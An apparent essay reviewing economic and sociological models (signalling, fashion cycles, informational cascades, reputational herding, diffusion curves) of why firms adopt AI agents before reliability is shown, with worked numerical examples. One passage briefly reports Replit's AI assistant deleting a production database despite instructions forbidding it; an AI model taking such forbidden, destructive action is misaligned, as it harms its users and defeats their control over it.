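# Status-driven adoption of AI and its effect on how soon insufficiently tested systems are deployed

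## The question and what would count as an answer

Status-driven adoption means taking up a technology because of how having it makes the owner look to other people. The AI products most at issue now are agents, which are systems built on a language model that use other software to carry out tasks with several steps, such as answering a customer and then issuing the refund. Suppose an insurer reads that its main competitor is using an AI agent to handle claims. Within a month the insurer buys one too and announces it, before anyone has measured how often the agent gets the insurer's own claims wrong.

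The purchase may be vanity, or it may be good sense if the competitor is about to settle claims at half the cost. Real cases tend to be consistent with both explanations. The law firm A&O Shearman announced a firmwide rollout of Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, in February 2023, and Law360 reports that Linklaters and White & Case have since made firmwide deals with Harvey's Swedish rival Legora. At a forum run by Harvey, one speaker told the audience "You really don't have time now to sit back and wait". Another firm, Honigman, adopted Harvey after the vendor approached it, and worked out what to use it for later. Law360's *How Honigman Tested Harvey's AI Tool Without Use Cases* describes this order as unusual, since firms typically go to a vendor with a use in mind.

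### The claim in four links

The worry about such purchases reaches beyond the buyer. If enough customers buy for show, the companies that sell or give out AI systems (the vendors) may have less reason to test them before release. The argument runs as a chain:

1. Some buyers want AI for status or because it is new.
2. They therefore adopt sooner than the evidence of reliability would justify.
3. Demand therefore depends less on reliability.
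4. Vendors respond by testing less or releasing sooner.

Each of these steps can happen without leading to the next. A company may want prestige but wait to adopt an AI agent, because a public mistake by the agent would damage its reputation. It may adopt early to impress others but still choose the most reliable product available. Even if some companies buy without checking reliability, they may be too few to influence a vendor that earns most of its revenue from customers who ask for error rates. And a vendor with careless customers may keep testing because it fears lawsuits, regulators or the loss of one large client.

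Vendors can also rush for reasons unrelated to buyers' desire for status, such as a rival's upcoming launch, so hasty releases alone are poor evidence that status-driven adoption leads to earlier deployment. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes large technology companies withdrawing generative AI features within days of shipping them. These withdrawals suggest thin testing, but the companies were presumably responding to someone's displeasure, which fits badly with the idea that buyers have stopped caring about quality.

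A company can sensibly adopt an unproven AI system early when a trial costs little and is the only way to find out whether the system works. To judge whether it adopted the system "sooner than the evidence would justify," we can compare its decision with the one it would have made, given the same information, if nobody could see the choice and the product's novelty had no appeal. If it would have waited, status or novelty led it to adopt sooner.

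### Five motives, one sales curve

The simplest motive for adopting early is expected usefulness, where the buyer thinks the system will save money or do better work. A buyer who is learning from others takes their purchases as evidence that the product is good. A buyer who fears falling behind adopts because rivals or peers are adopting, which can reflect a concern about image or a sound judgement about competition. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) covers a survey in which most executives adopted for this reason. A buyer with a status motive wants the product for what having it signals to other people. A buyer with a novelty motive wants it because it is new, and would want it just as much if nobody else knew they had it.

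Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners whose AI agents were in production or pilot use. Of the 66 who answered the question about why they had built an agent, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason. Usefulness is therefore a reasonable default explanation for adoption. However, the respondents were largely engineers within reach of the researchers' own networks, and their answers don't explain why their companies wanted an agent that year rather than two years later.

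Sales figures will not settle the matter. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, compared two accounts of how a product spreads. In the first, people copy one another. If Y is the share of the population that has adopted, it grows at the rate

dY/dt = (p + qY)(1 − Y)

where p is the pull of the product on people who ignore everyone else and q is the added pull of earlier adopters. When q is larger than p, total adoption traces an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. In the second account nobody copies anybody. Each person has a price ceiling that depends on income, incomes are unequal, and the price falls steadily. The share that has bought by a given date is then the share whose ceiling lies above that day's price, and this traces an S as well. Put "error rate" in place of "price" and the consequence for AI is plain: a market of sober companies, each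 waiting until agents are good enough for its own work, can produce the same curve as a market of imitators.

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more hopeful about adoption curves, arguing that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave a characteristic "footprint" on their shape. With good data, it might therefore be possible to distinguish social learning from the other two. But "social influence" covers anyone who adopts once enough others have, including status seekers, companies afraid of looking backward and companies afraid of losing customers.

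A deeper problem is that an onlooker who sees a peer buy a product normally learns two things at once, that the peer judged it worth buying and that the peer now owns it. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated the two in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*. In 2012 a Brazilian brokerage working with them telephoned 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives and offered a new investment with a minimum stake of about $1,000. A lottery decided whether a first investor who said yes got it. In pairs where the first investor had said yes, 42% of second investors bought when told nothing about that choice, 71% when told that the first investor had wanted the investment but lost the lottery, and 93% when told that the first investor had wanted it and got it.

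Learning from the friend's choice added 29 percentage points, and the friend's owning the investment added another 22. The 22 points include the pleasure of following the same investment together as well as any effect of status. These figures come from a financial product and do not carry over to software, but the method does. Applying it to AI would require a case in which a rival publicly chooses an AI agent and then, through some accident, cannot deploy it. A company that was only learning from the rival's judgement should still adopt the agent.

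### Observations that could separate the motives

Lotteries of that kind are rare, but the five motives also predict different behaviour in ordinary markets.

| Motive | Does adoption rise when others can see the use? | Does the product sit unused? | When does the buyer drop it? | Does news of failures slow adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | No | Only by mistake | When results disappoint | Yes |
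| Learning from others | No | Only by mistake | When results disappoint | Yes, above all failures at the firms it copied |
| Fear of falling behind | If the concern is image | If the concern is image | When rivals drop it | Little, while rivals carry on |
| Status | Yes | Often | When everyone has one | Little, unless the failures are embarrassing |
| Novelty | No | After the first trials | When something newer arrives | Little |

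The clearest of these tests is whether people use AI more when others can see them, because a useful tool is as useful in private as in public. But a manager who can see who uses AI can also reward them for it, and an employee who uses AI to earn a bonus is not seeking status. A fair test therefore has to vary who can see the use while keeping pay the same.

Unused software is weaker evidence of status-driven adoption. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviewed 197 articles and found that adoption does not guarantee meaningful use, but the causes it lists are mostly mundane, such as employees distrusting the tool or fearing for their jobs, poor training, and a failure to redesign work around the tool.

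Quick abandonment is also ambiguous evidence of status-driven adoption. In a global survey reported in Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. That suggests many of them deployed before they knew enough, but withdrawal alone doesn't show why they bought the agents, and a company that withdraws a failing agent is at least monitoring it. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes companies, including Adobe and Salesforce, moving to fewer, more targeted deployments and rigorously measuring their outcomes, which a buyer who only wanted to be seen with an agent would have little reason to do.

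Failures of AI tools are often in the news. Replit's AI assistant, for example, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If sales of similar tools held steady after such an episode, that would count somewhat against usefulness as the main motive, though buyers might also have believed that the vendor had fixed the fault or that their own use was different. The observations are stronger evidence together than separately, because usefulness is a poor explanation for a company buying a tool only when others are watching, leaving it unused, and keeping it despite bad news.

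### Buying, announcing, trying and relying

"Adoption" covers at least four acts. A company buys a system when it pays or signs for it, and announces it when it tells investors, customers or staff. It tries the system when people check the results before anything depends on them, and relies on the system when the output takes effect without that check. Only reliance exposes people to the system's failures. A company that lets a system change live customer records unchecked is already relying on it, even if it calls the project a pilot.

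Companies' announcements about AI have grown faster than their reported use of it. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, compared the US securities filings of S&P 500 companies from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. Passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, but passages describing AI in actual operation became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Karasan warns that the other passages may still describe a real risk or an evaluation under way. Companies also rushed to announce rivals to the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, while most were still working out who may do what, according to one executive quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

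Companies have also tried agents more than they have come to rely on them. Fortune (2025) reported that IT was the business function with the most use of agents at scale, and that even there only 2% of respondents called theirs "fully scaled", with a further 8% "scaling". Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied, about 68% took fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene, and just over half served the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm. These were comparatively successful projects, observed between April and November 2025, so they may make deployments in general look better than they are. But they show that a company can adopt agents early and still keep its exposure small.

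An AI agent that a company buys for show and never relies on harms only the company's shareholders. But the vendor earns the same fee whether or not the customer uses the agent, and a customer that doesn't use it never meets the failures that might have made it complain or leave. Unused purchases could therefore make demand depend less on reliability.

### Reliability for a particular task

Demonstrated reliability is the evidence, available to the buyer at the time of adoption, of how often a system fails at the task the buyer wants it for. The specific task matters because reliability, under the standard engineering definition that Pan and colleagues follow, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. A figure measured in one environment does not apply to another. The insurer's agent may have an excellent record on another company's motor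 claims but none on this company's flood claims, which involve the company's own forms and twenty-year-old database.

General ability is not a substitute for the missing figure either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) splits reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs (consistency), copes with changed conditions or wording (robustness), and can tell when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since a user can plan around consistent failure. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on each task scores only 0.36.

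Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two standard tests. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and hardly any on open-ended assistant work. Newer models did judge their own chances of being right more accurately and broke fewer rules. The evidence is narrow, since there were only two tests and one had just 26 tasks left after the researchers removed those with known errors. Still, the distinction between accuracy and reliability is convincing, and how much reliability is enough depends on how the system will be used. The researchers note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

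A buyer who has seen an agent perform single steps almost flawlessly has learned little about how reliably it completes long tasks, because the chance of failure grows with each step. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, it completes a fifty-step job about 60% of the time.

Evidence for a particular use is often hard to get, even for those who want it. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% worked without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. One team built voice agents around each client's own tools and local way of speaking, which no standard test could cover. Another, working on insurance approvals, learned of errors only when money was lost or a patient's approval came late. Most teams instead tested their systems by having people check the output. Younger companies seem to check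 less thoroughly. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation.

Buyers see even less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, 23 agents had no information on outside testing, and only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Vendors may have tested more than they published, and a large customer can ask for results in private. But many buyers can only learn the error rate for their own work by adopting the system and counting its errors. Adopting a system without that figure therefore does not show that a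 company bought it for status. Whether the company then counts the errors is better evidence of its motive.

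## Models of why a buyer adopts before the evidence is in

A company may have a reason to buy an AI agent even if it cannot find out how often the agent fails. Economists and sociologists have modelled such decisions for decades, usually for job applicants, restaurants or investment managers. The buyers in most of these models are rational, but a product that doesn't work can still spread among them. The models differ in what the buyer gains from adopting, which may be a better reputation, information from other buyers, or protection from blame. The type of gain determines whether better evidence of reliability would change the buyer's mind.

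### Adopting to look capable

Customers and investors often cannot tell how well a company is run, just as employers cannot tell how productive a job applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the standard model of the employers' problem. Applicants have some characteristics they cannot change, such as age, and others they can change by spending money or effort, such as education. Spence calls the changeable ones signals. Employers form beliefs about how signals relate to productivity, set wages accordingly, and later learn how productive their new staff are. The market is in equilibrium when that experience gives employers no reason to change their beliefs.

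In Spence's numerical example, one group of applicants produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises an applicant's wage by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. It costs the less productive applicants y* and the more productive applicants y*/2, so if y* is between 1 and 2, all of the more productive applicants reach it and none of the others do. Education does not raise anyone's productivity in this example, and it works as a signal only because it costs the less productive group more.

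Early adoption of AI can work the same way. Suppose that being thought capable is worth 10 to a firm, because it attracts customers and recruits. Outsiders believe that firms adopting AI agents early are capable and all others are ordinary. Early adoption costs a capable firm 6 and an ordinary firm 14, because the ordinary firm's records are in worse order and it has fewer engineers to catch the agent's mistakes.

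- A capable firm that adopts gains 10 − 6 = 4.
- An ordinary firm that adopts gains 10 − 14 = −4, which is a loss.

Only the capable firms adopt. That is what outsiders expected, so they keep their belief.

This calculation leaves out any benefit from using the agent. Even if the agent is useless, a capable firm gains by spending 6 on it, because an ordinary firm would have to spend 14 to look the same. If the agent saved every firm 15, every firm would buy it for the savings alone, and outsiders could no longer tell from its use which firms are capable. Spence makes the same point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is too productive for its cost.

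Adoption can also stop working as a signal if the product becomes more reliable. Suppose the vendor improves the agent until an ordinary firm can run it at a cost of 9. An ordinary firm would then gain 1 by adopting it as capable firms do, so adoption would no longer show which firms are capable. A firm that buys for the signal therefore has some reason to prefer a product that is hard to run. Few executives would describe their purchases this way, but Spence notes that people can respond to the rewards for a signal without thinking of themselves as signalling.

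Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If half of all firms are capable and nobody signals, outsiders treat every firm as average, and each firm gets 5. With signalling, a capable firm ends up with 4 and an ordinary one with 0. No firm can fix this alone, because outsiders would mistake a capable firm that didn't signal for an ordinary one.

Now suppose cheap subscriptions cut the cost of adoption to 2 for a capable firm and 4 for an ordinary one. If outsiders still took adoption as proof of capability, an ordinary firm would gain 10 − 4 = 6 by adopting, so ordinary firms adopt as well. Once outsiders see every firm adopt, an adopter's reputation is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0, because half of the firms are capable.

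- A capable firm that adopts keeps 5 − 2 = 3.
- An ordinary firm that adopts keeps 5 − 4 = 1.
- A firm that abstains gets 0, because outsiders take it for ordinary.

Every firm adopts, so outsiders learn nothing about any of them. They still know only that half of firms are capable, as they did before anyone bought an agent, and each firm has lost what it spent. Spence shows that a useless requirement of this kind can be stable in a job market, even if the signal costs both groups of workers the same amount.

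The outcome depends heavily on what outsiders would think of a firm that abstained. In equilibrium every firm adopts, so that belief is never tested. If outsiders drew no conclusion from either choice, every firm could keep its 5 and avoid paying for the subscription. If fewer than 40% of firms were capable, an adopter's average premium would be less than the 4 that adoption costs an ordinary firm, and some ordinary firms would not adopt.

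The fear of falling behind here concerns only image, since no rival in the example becomes cheaper or better by using AI. It also gives firms a reason to choose the least expensive act that outsiders will accept as a sign of capability. Subscriptions make an agent cheap to buy and announce, but they do little to reduce the risk of letting it change customer records unchecked. An ordinary firm might therefore match a capable one in announcements while relying on the agent much less. Outsiders could tell the two apart by asking for error rates. The model is weaker as an account of AI because its audience is an employer, who eventually sees how productive an employee is, whereas an investor may never learn whether a company's agents worked.

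### Status goods and fashion

The firms in that example want a reputation because it pays, but people may also want status for its own sake. Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that wealthy people buy conspicuous goods to advertise their wealth. Many later writers assumed that such buyers enjoy a good more when it costs more. Bagwell and Bernheim (1992), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, object that people want status and get no pleasure from being overcharged, so they set out to derive the taste for high prices from the desire for status.

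In their model a household divides its money between a good that other people can see and one that they cannot. Its satisfaction is

U = u(x) + v(z) + λR

where x is the quantity of the visible good, z is the quantity of the hidden good, R is what other people believe the household's wealth to be, and λ is how much it cares about their opinion. Only the visible good can serve as a signal. A rich household has to spend enough on it that a poorer one would not find it worthwhile to copy.

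A rich household could signal its wealth by buying a large quantity at an ordinary price, and normally it would, since it would at least have more of the good. Bagwell and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, find that it overpays only when extra display is no longer harder on the poor than on the rich, that is, when preferences violate the "single-crossing property" on which signalling models usually rely. For example, a household that is likely to go bankrupt keeps a protected minimum whatever it spends, so it loses little by spending another dollar on display. To deter such a household from imitating it, the rich household does better to pay a very high price for a small quantity. "Budget" brands sold at cost can then exist alongside "luxury" brands that are no better but sell for more.

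A company that pays extra for a famous AI system when a cheaper one would do the same work may be buying a luxury brand in this sense. The price premium alone would not prove it, since the company might value better support or security. The model is also better at explaining why buyers overpay than why they buy too soon, because it assumes that they know exactly what they are getting and that the luxury brand works as well as the budget one.

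A theory of fashion adds the timing. Pesendorfer (1995), in *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles*, models a monopolist whose designs serve as signals in a "dating game", where people use them to show their own type and to judge other people's. In Pesendorfer's working-paper version, creating a design has a fixed cost and each copy costs nothing to make. The cycle runs in four steps:

1. The designer sells a new design at a high price. Only high types, such as the wealthy, find it worth buying, so owning it identifies them.
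2. After they have bought it, the designer can earn more only by selling to other people, and lowers the price.
3. Lower types buy the design, and it becomes a poorer guide to who its owner is.
4. Once enough people own it, high types will pay for a new way to stand apart. A new design then covers its fixed cost and makes the old one obsolete.

The first buyers drop the old design because it has spread, even though it is as well made as ever. Pesendorfer also finds that under some conditions a ban on fashion would make every consumer better off, because people keep paying to regain a distinction that the next price cut will destroy.

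Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004) object in *Fashion Cycles in Economics* that Pesendorfer's article leaves unclear what it is meant to explain and that its story lacks factual relevance. In *Response to “Fashion Cycles in Economics”*, Pesendorfer restates the mechanism, in which price cuts gradually destroy the value of the signal. This clarifies the logic but does not show that any real market works this way. Software fits the cost assumptions fairly well because it is expensive to create and cheap to copy, although every use of an AI model takes some computing power. The market structure fits less well. Pesendorfer finds that competition among designers may lead to less frequent fashion changes than monopoly, so a quick succession of AI products from rival vendors is not in itself a sign of a fashion cycle.

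Fashion and the cheap-subscription example give opposite predictions about what happens once everyone has adopted. With cheap subscriptions nobody dares to leave, while in a fashion cycle the early adopters leave first. Which happens depends on whether outsiders can tell a company that has moved on from one that never started. A company can safely replace last year's chatbot with this year's agent because doing so doesn't make it look behind the times, but if it returns to doing the work by hand, it may be mistaken for a company that never adopted AI.

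*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) describes management fashions as short-lived collective beliefs spread by "fashion setters". An executive who follows one may sincerely think the technique works and have no interest in standing out. To tell such an executive from a status seeker, it would help to know whether the first companies to drop the product were those that had lost their lead or those whose executives had stopped believing in it.

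### Copying other buyers

Buyers who care only about whether a product works can also rush into a bad one. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially believes that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally trustworthy. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

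The second person can work out the first person's tip, which cancels out the second person's own. That leaves the 51%, which makes A the better bet. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, which would have been A with either tip, and so also goes to A. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed the private tip instead, everyone after that would have gone to B. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that each follower does to later ones by hiding useful information from them.

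Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow earlier people regardless of his or her own information. In a simple example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers decide one after another. Each buyer runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees what earlier buyers chose but not their trial results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a buyer follows its own trial.

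The first buyer adopts if its trial goes well. If the second buyer's trial contradicts the first buyer's choice, the evidence is balanced and the second buyer goes by its own result. Both choices therefore reveal the trials behind them. Suppose both buyers adopt and the third buyer's trial goes badly. A successful trial is 0.7/0.3 times as likely with a good product as with a bad one, and a failed trial is 0.3/0.7 times as likely. Starting from even odds, the third buyer multiplies the three pieces of evidence:

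(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

The third buyer adopts despite its own failed trial because the product still has a 70% chance of being good. It would also have adopted after a successful trial, so the fourth buyer learns nothing from the third buyer's choice. The fourth buyer faces the same odds and makes the same choice, as does every buyer after it.

To find how often this happens with a bad product, consider the first two trials. Both go well, misleadingly, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a cascade of adoption begins. Both go badly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a cascade of rejection begins. In the remaining 0.42 of cases the trials disagree, the evidence is balanced again, and the next two buyers are in the position of the first two. If P is the probability that a bad product ends in a cascade of adoption, then

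P = 0.09 + 0.42P, so P = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5%

Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that an undecided buyer tosses a coin. This raises the figure to about 24.7%, because some of the adoptions that start a cascade result from a coin toss.

Copying helps the individual buyer. A company that relied only on its own trial would adopt a bad product 30% of the time, roughly twice as often as a company late in the queue. But copying wastes information that the buyers have between them. If a hundred companies pooled their trial results, they would almost never get the answer wrong. Banerjee finds that people who did not yet know their place in a queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices, so that later people could learn from several independent decisions.

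A cascade can also hold adoption back. By the same calculation, buyers end up in a cascade of rejecting a good product 15.5% of the time. These models also fix the order in which buyers decide, whereas real companies can wait. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people can delay, each has an incentive to let someone else decide first, and that delay is least attractive to whoever has the best information. Learning from others should therefore produce a slow start followed by a rush. If the best-informed company goes first, everyone else copies it, so the whole market's decision depends on one company's trial.

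The rush should also be easy to stop, because even ten thousand adoptions in a cascade reflect only the few trials that started it. Suppose two adoptions have started a cascade, and someone then publishes a failed test as accurate as one private trial. The failed test cancels one of the two successful trials, so the next company whose own trial fails finds the evidence balanced and declines. Companies' choices begin to reveal their trial results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with uniform behaviour that comes from penalties for deviance, a taste for conformity, or a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it. Those kinds of uniformity grow stronger as more people join. Competitive pressure to adopt AI would belong with them if each rival's adoption increased the disadvantage of going without it.

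Even a little public evidence makes a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider 1,000 decisions about a good product, with private signals that are 75% accurate. They calculate that people end up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 when there is no public information. An average of one public result per thousand people raises that probability to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. Staufer and colleagues found that few developers of AI agents publish such results.

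How well the model applies to AI depends partly on what companies can see of one another's adoption. Companies can adopt in degrees, and one that buys ten licences shows more doubt than one that buys ten thousand. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range, so bad cascades should be rarer if companies can see the size of one another's deployments. But they mostly see announcements, which makes the problem worse, because a company may treat an announcement as a favourable trial when nobody ran one.

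### Managers who would rather fail together

Buyers in a cascade gain or lose by their own decisions, but in a large company an employee usually chooses the software. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who care about their reputations in the job market may copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. Copying can be rational for the manager even when it is wasteful for society.

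Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, restate the model and correct part of it. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each may be "smart", with useful private information, or "dumb", with information that is only noise, and neither knows their own type. Employers in the job market see the managers' choices and, later, whether the investment paid off. The managers care only about how likely these employers think it is that they are smart.

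A numerical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half of managers are smart and judge an AI product correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. A manager picked at random is right 70% of the time. Everyone initially thinks the product has a 60% chance of working. The company gains 1 if it adopts a product that works and loses 2 if it adopts one that fails.

The first manager, Ana, judges the product favourably, which raises the estimated chance that it works to 78%, and she adopts it. The market's estimate of the chance that she is smart then rises from 50% to 64% if the product works, or falls to 17% if it fails.

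The second manager, Ben, works at another company with the same costs and gains. He sees Ana adopt but judges the product unfavourably himself. Their judgements cancel out, so the chance that the product works is 60% again, and adopting it would cost his company 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). But adopting is better for his reputation. If he declines, the market infers that his judgement was unfavourable. There is a 60% chance that the product works and declining looks like a mistake, which lowers the market's estimate of him to 17%, and a 40% chance that it fails and declining looks wise, which raises the estimate to 64%. The average is 36%. If he adopts, the estimate stays at 50% whether or not the product works, because any manager in his place would have adopted after Ana and the market learns nothing about him.

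Ben adopts. If the product fails, Ana's standing falls to 17% and Ben's does not change, so he loses less by failing with the crowd than she does by failing alone.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that such herding required smart managers to make similar mistakes. If good judges tend to see the same thing, disagreement between two managers gives the market a reason to doubt them both, so the follower avoids disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this assumption is necessary only in special cases, such as when success and failure start out exactly equally likely in a symmetric version of the model. Ben copies Ana even though their judgements are independent. Similar information does strengthen the effect. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which offers the mechanism as one reason why firms imitate each other, also finds more herding when experts' information is highly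 correlated. Executives who all listen to the same consultants on AI would fit that description. The paper also finds that managers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own judgement more and a bad outcome hurts them less.

Managers' concern for their reputations can also delay adoption. If everyone initially thought the product had a 40% chance of working and the first manager declined it, even a second manager who judged it favourably would decline it. Concern for reputation therefore speeds up AI adoption only where the prevailing view is favourable. The assumption that managers care only about their reputations is also extreme. A bonus tied to the product's measured results, for example, would give Ben a reason to act on his doubts.

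Outside observers may find it hard to distinguish reputational herding from a cascade. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the two models lead to the same choices in one special case. Banerjee's account of the difference suggests comparing owner-managed firms with those run by hired managers. In a cascade, people keep all the returns from their decisions, so it should affect owner-managed firms as much as any others. Reputational herding depends on employees trying to convince someone else of their ability, so it should be stronger in firms with hired managers.

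A broader account from sociology does not depend on anyone's career. In a 1983 article, "The Iron Cage Revisited", Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, they pointed to regulatory pressure, professional norms and the need to reduce uncertainty, rather than the pursuit of efficiency. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* reports that the article became the most cited in its journal's history.

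Uncertainty is the part of the theory most relevant to AI. A company that doesn't understand a technology, or isn't sure what it wants from it, can decide what a proper company does by copying an organisation that looks successful. This resembles a cascade, but the copier need not estimate how likely the product is to work. It may copy the outward form, such as an AI strategy or a head of AI, without the practices that made the form useful elsewhere. The theory is less precise than the economic models and harder to refute, because almost any resemblance between companies fits it. It becomes testable when it predicts whom a company will copy. A company that wants to look legitimate would copy prestigious companies, even if their work has little in common with its own, whereas one that wants information would copy companies that do similar work.

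### Predictions to set against the evidence

The models differ most in how they expect buyers to respond to bad news. Buyers in a cascade want a product that works, so one credible public test showing that it doesn't can end the cascade. A firm that adopts to avoid looking ordinary will carry on after the same test as long as outsiders think less of firms that abstain. A failed trial inside the company is less useful for telling the models apart, since buyers in a cascade, managers like Ben and firms that adopt for show may all disregard it.

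None of these models includes a buyer who simply enjoys new things, or a rival that takes the buyer's customers by using AI well. Evidence of either would suggest a motive that is not in the table. The original papers contain little about how much a buyer uses a product after adopting it, so the entries on depth of use are inferences from what the buyer gains in each model.

| Model | Whose view of the purchase matters? | When does the buyer abandon the product? | How does the buyer respond to bad news? | How deeply does the buyer use it? |
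|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, only capable firms adopt (Spence) | Outsiders must see the firm adopt | When adoption no longer sets it apart | Little response while adoption still impresses outsiders | As deeply as outsiders can check |
| Signalling, every firm adopts (Spence) | Outsiders must see who abstains | When outsiders stop thinking less of abstainers | Little response while abstaining still looks bad | As little as outsiders will accept |
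| Status goods (Bagwell and Bernheim) | Other people must see the brand | When the brand no longer suggests wealth | Little response unless the brand becomes embarrassing | Normal use, at an inflated price |
| Fashion cycle (Pesendorfer) | Other people must see that the product is current | When it has spread and a newer one is on sale | Little response; wide ownership matters more | Visible use while it is current |
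| Informational cascade (Banerjee; Bikhchandani and colleagues) | The buyer must see earlier buyers; nobody need see the buyer | When public evidence turns against it | Ignores its own failed trial; responds strongly to public tests | Full use, since it expects the product to work |
| Managers' reputations (Scharfstein and Stein) | The job market must see the manager's choice | When other managers do, or when public opinion turns | Suppresses private doubts; moves with public opinion | About as deeply as other managers |
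| Imitation under uncertainty (DiMaggio and Powell) | The buyer must see respected organisations; its own audience must see the resemblance | When respected organisations do | Little response while those organisations carry on | Often the outward form only |

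## What the spread of earlier technologies shows

Older technologies are useful comparisons for AI because we know how they turned out. Studies of their spread go back at least to the 1920s. Most measure whether people adopt a technology after others have, not whether they do so for status, though a few come closer to measuring that motive.

### Rogers's account and the Bass model

Everett Rogers, a professor of rural sociology, drew together more than 500 studies of how new ideas spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He sorts people by how early they adopt, from first to last: innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). These percentages are a convention, set by cutting a bell curve of adoption dates at fixed distances from its average. Adding up the bell curve over time produces an S-shaped curve of total adoption.

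Rogers also lists five properties that help an innovation spread. The first is relative advantage, meaning how much better it seems than whatever it replaces. The others are compatibility with existing habits, simplicity, the chance to try it on a small scale, and how easily other people can observe it. Rogers counts social prestige as part of relative advantage, along with money and convenience. That is reasonable for predicting sales, since a farmer's tractor purchase counts as a sale even if part of the motive was to impress the neighbours. But when a study measures relative advantage only as a whole, readers can't tell how much of it was prestige.

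The earliest adopters in Rogers's account tend to have higher social status than other people. This doesn't show that they adopt for status, because they also tend to have more money and can better afford a failure. Concern for appearances can also slow adoption. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, health workers spent two years trying to persuade people to boil their drinking water, with little success. The villagers associated boiled water with illness, so healthy people did not want to drink it.

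In 1969 Frank Bass published the copying model that Kandler and Steele later compared with one of falling prices. For someone who has not yet adopted, the chance of adopting now is

p + qF(t)

where F(t) is the share of people who have already adopted, and p and q are the pulls of the product and of earlier adopters. If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.38, which are typical values for consumer products, a person without the product has a 3% chance of buying it at launch and a 22% chance once half the population owns it.

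q reflects anything that makes adoption more attractive over time, so a large q doesn't necessarily indicate imitation. Suppose each company will buy an AI agent once its error rate falls below some limit. The limits follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the vendor steadily improves the agent.

| Agent's error rate | Companies that have adopted | Share of the remaining companies that adopted at this step |
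|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | – |
| 13% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 7% | 84% | 68% |
| 4% | 98% | 86% |

Companies become more likely to adopt as more of the others do. Fitting the Bass model to these figures would give a large q, the coefficient for imitation, even though no company paid attention to another.

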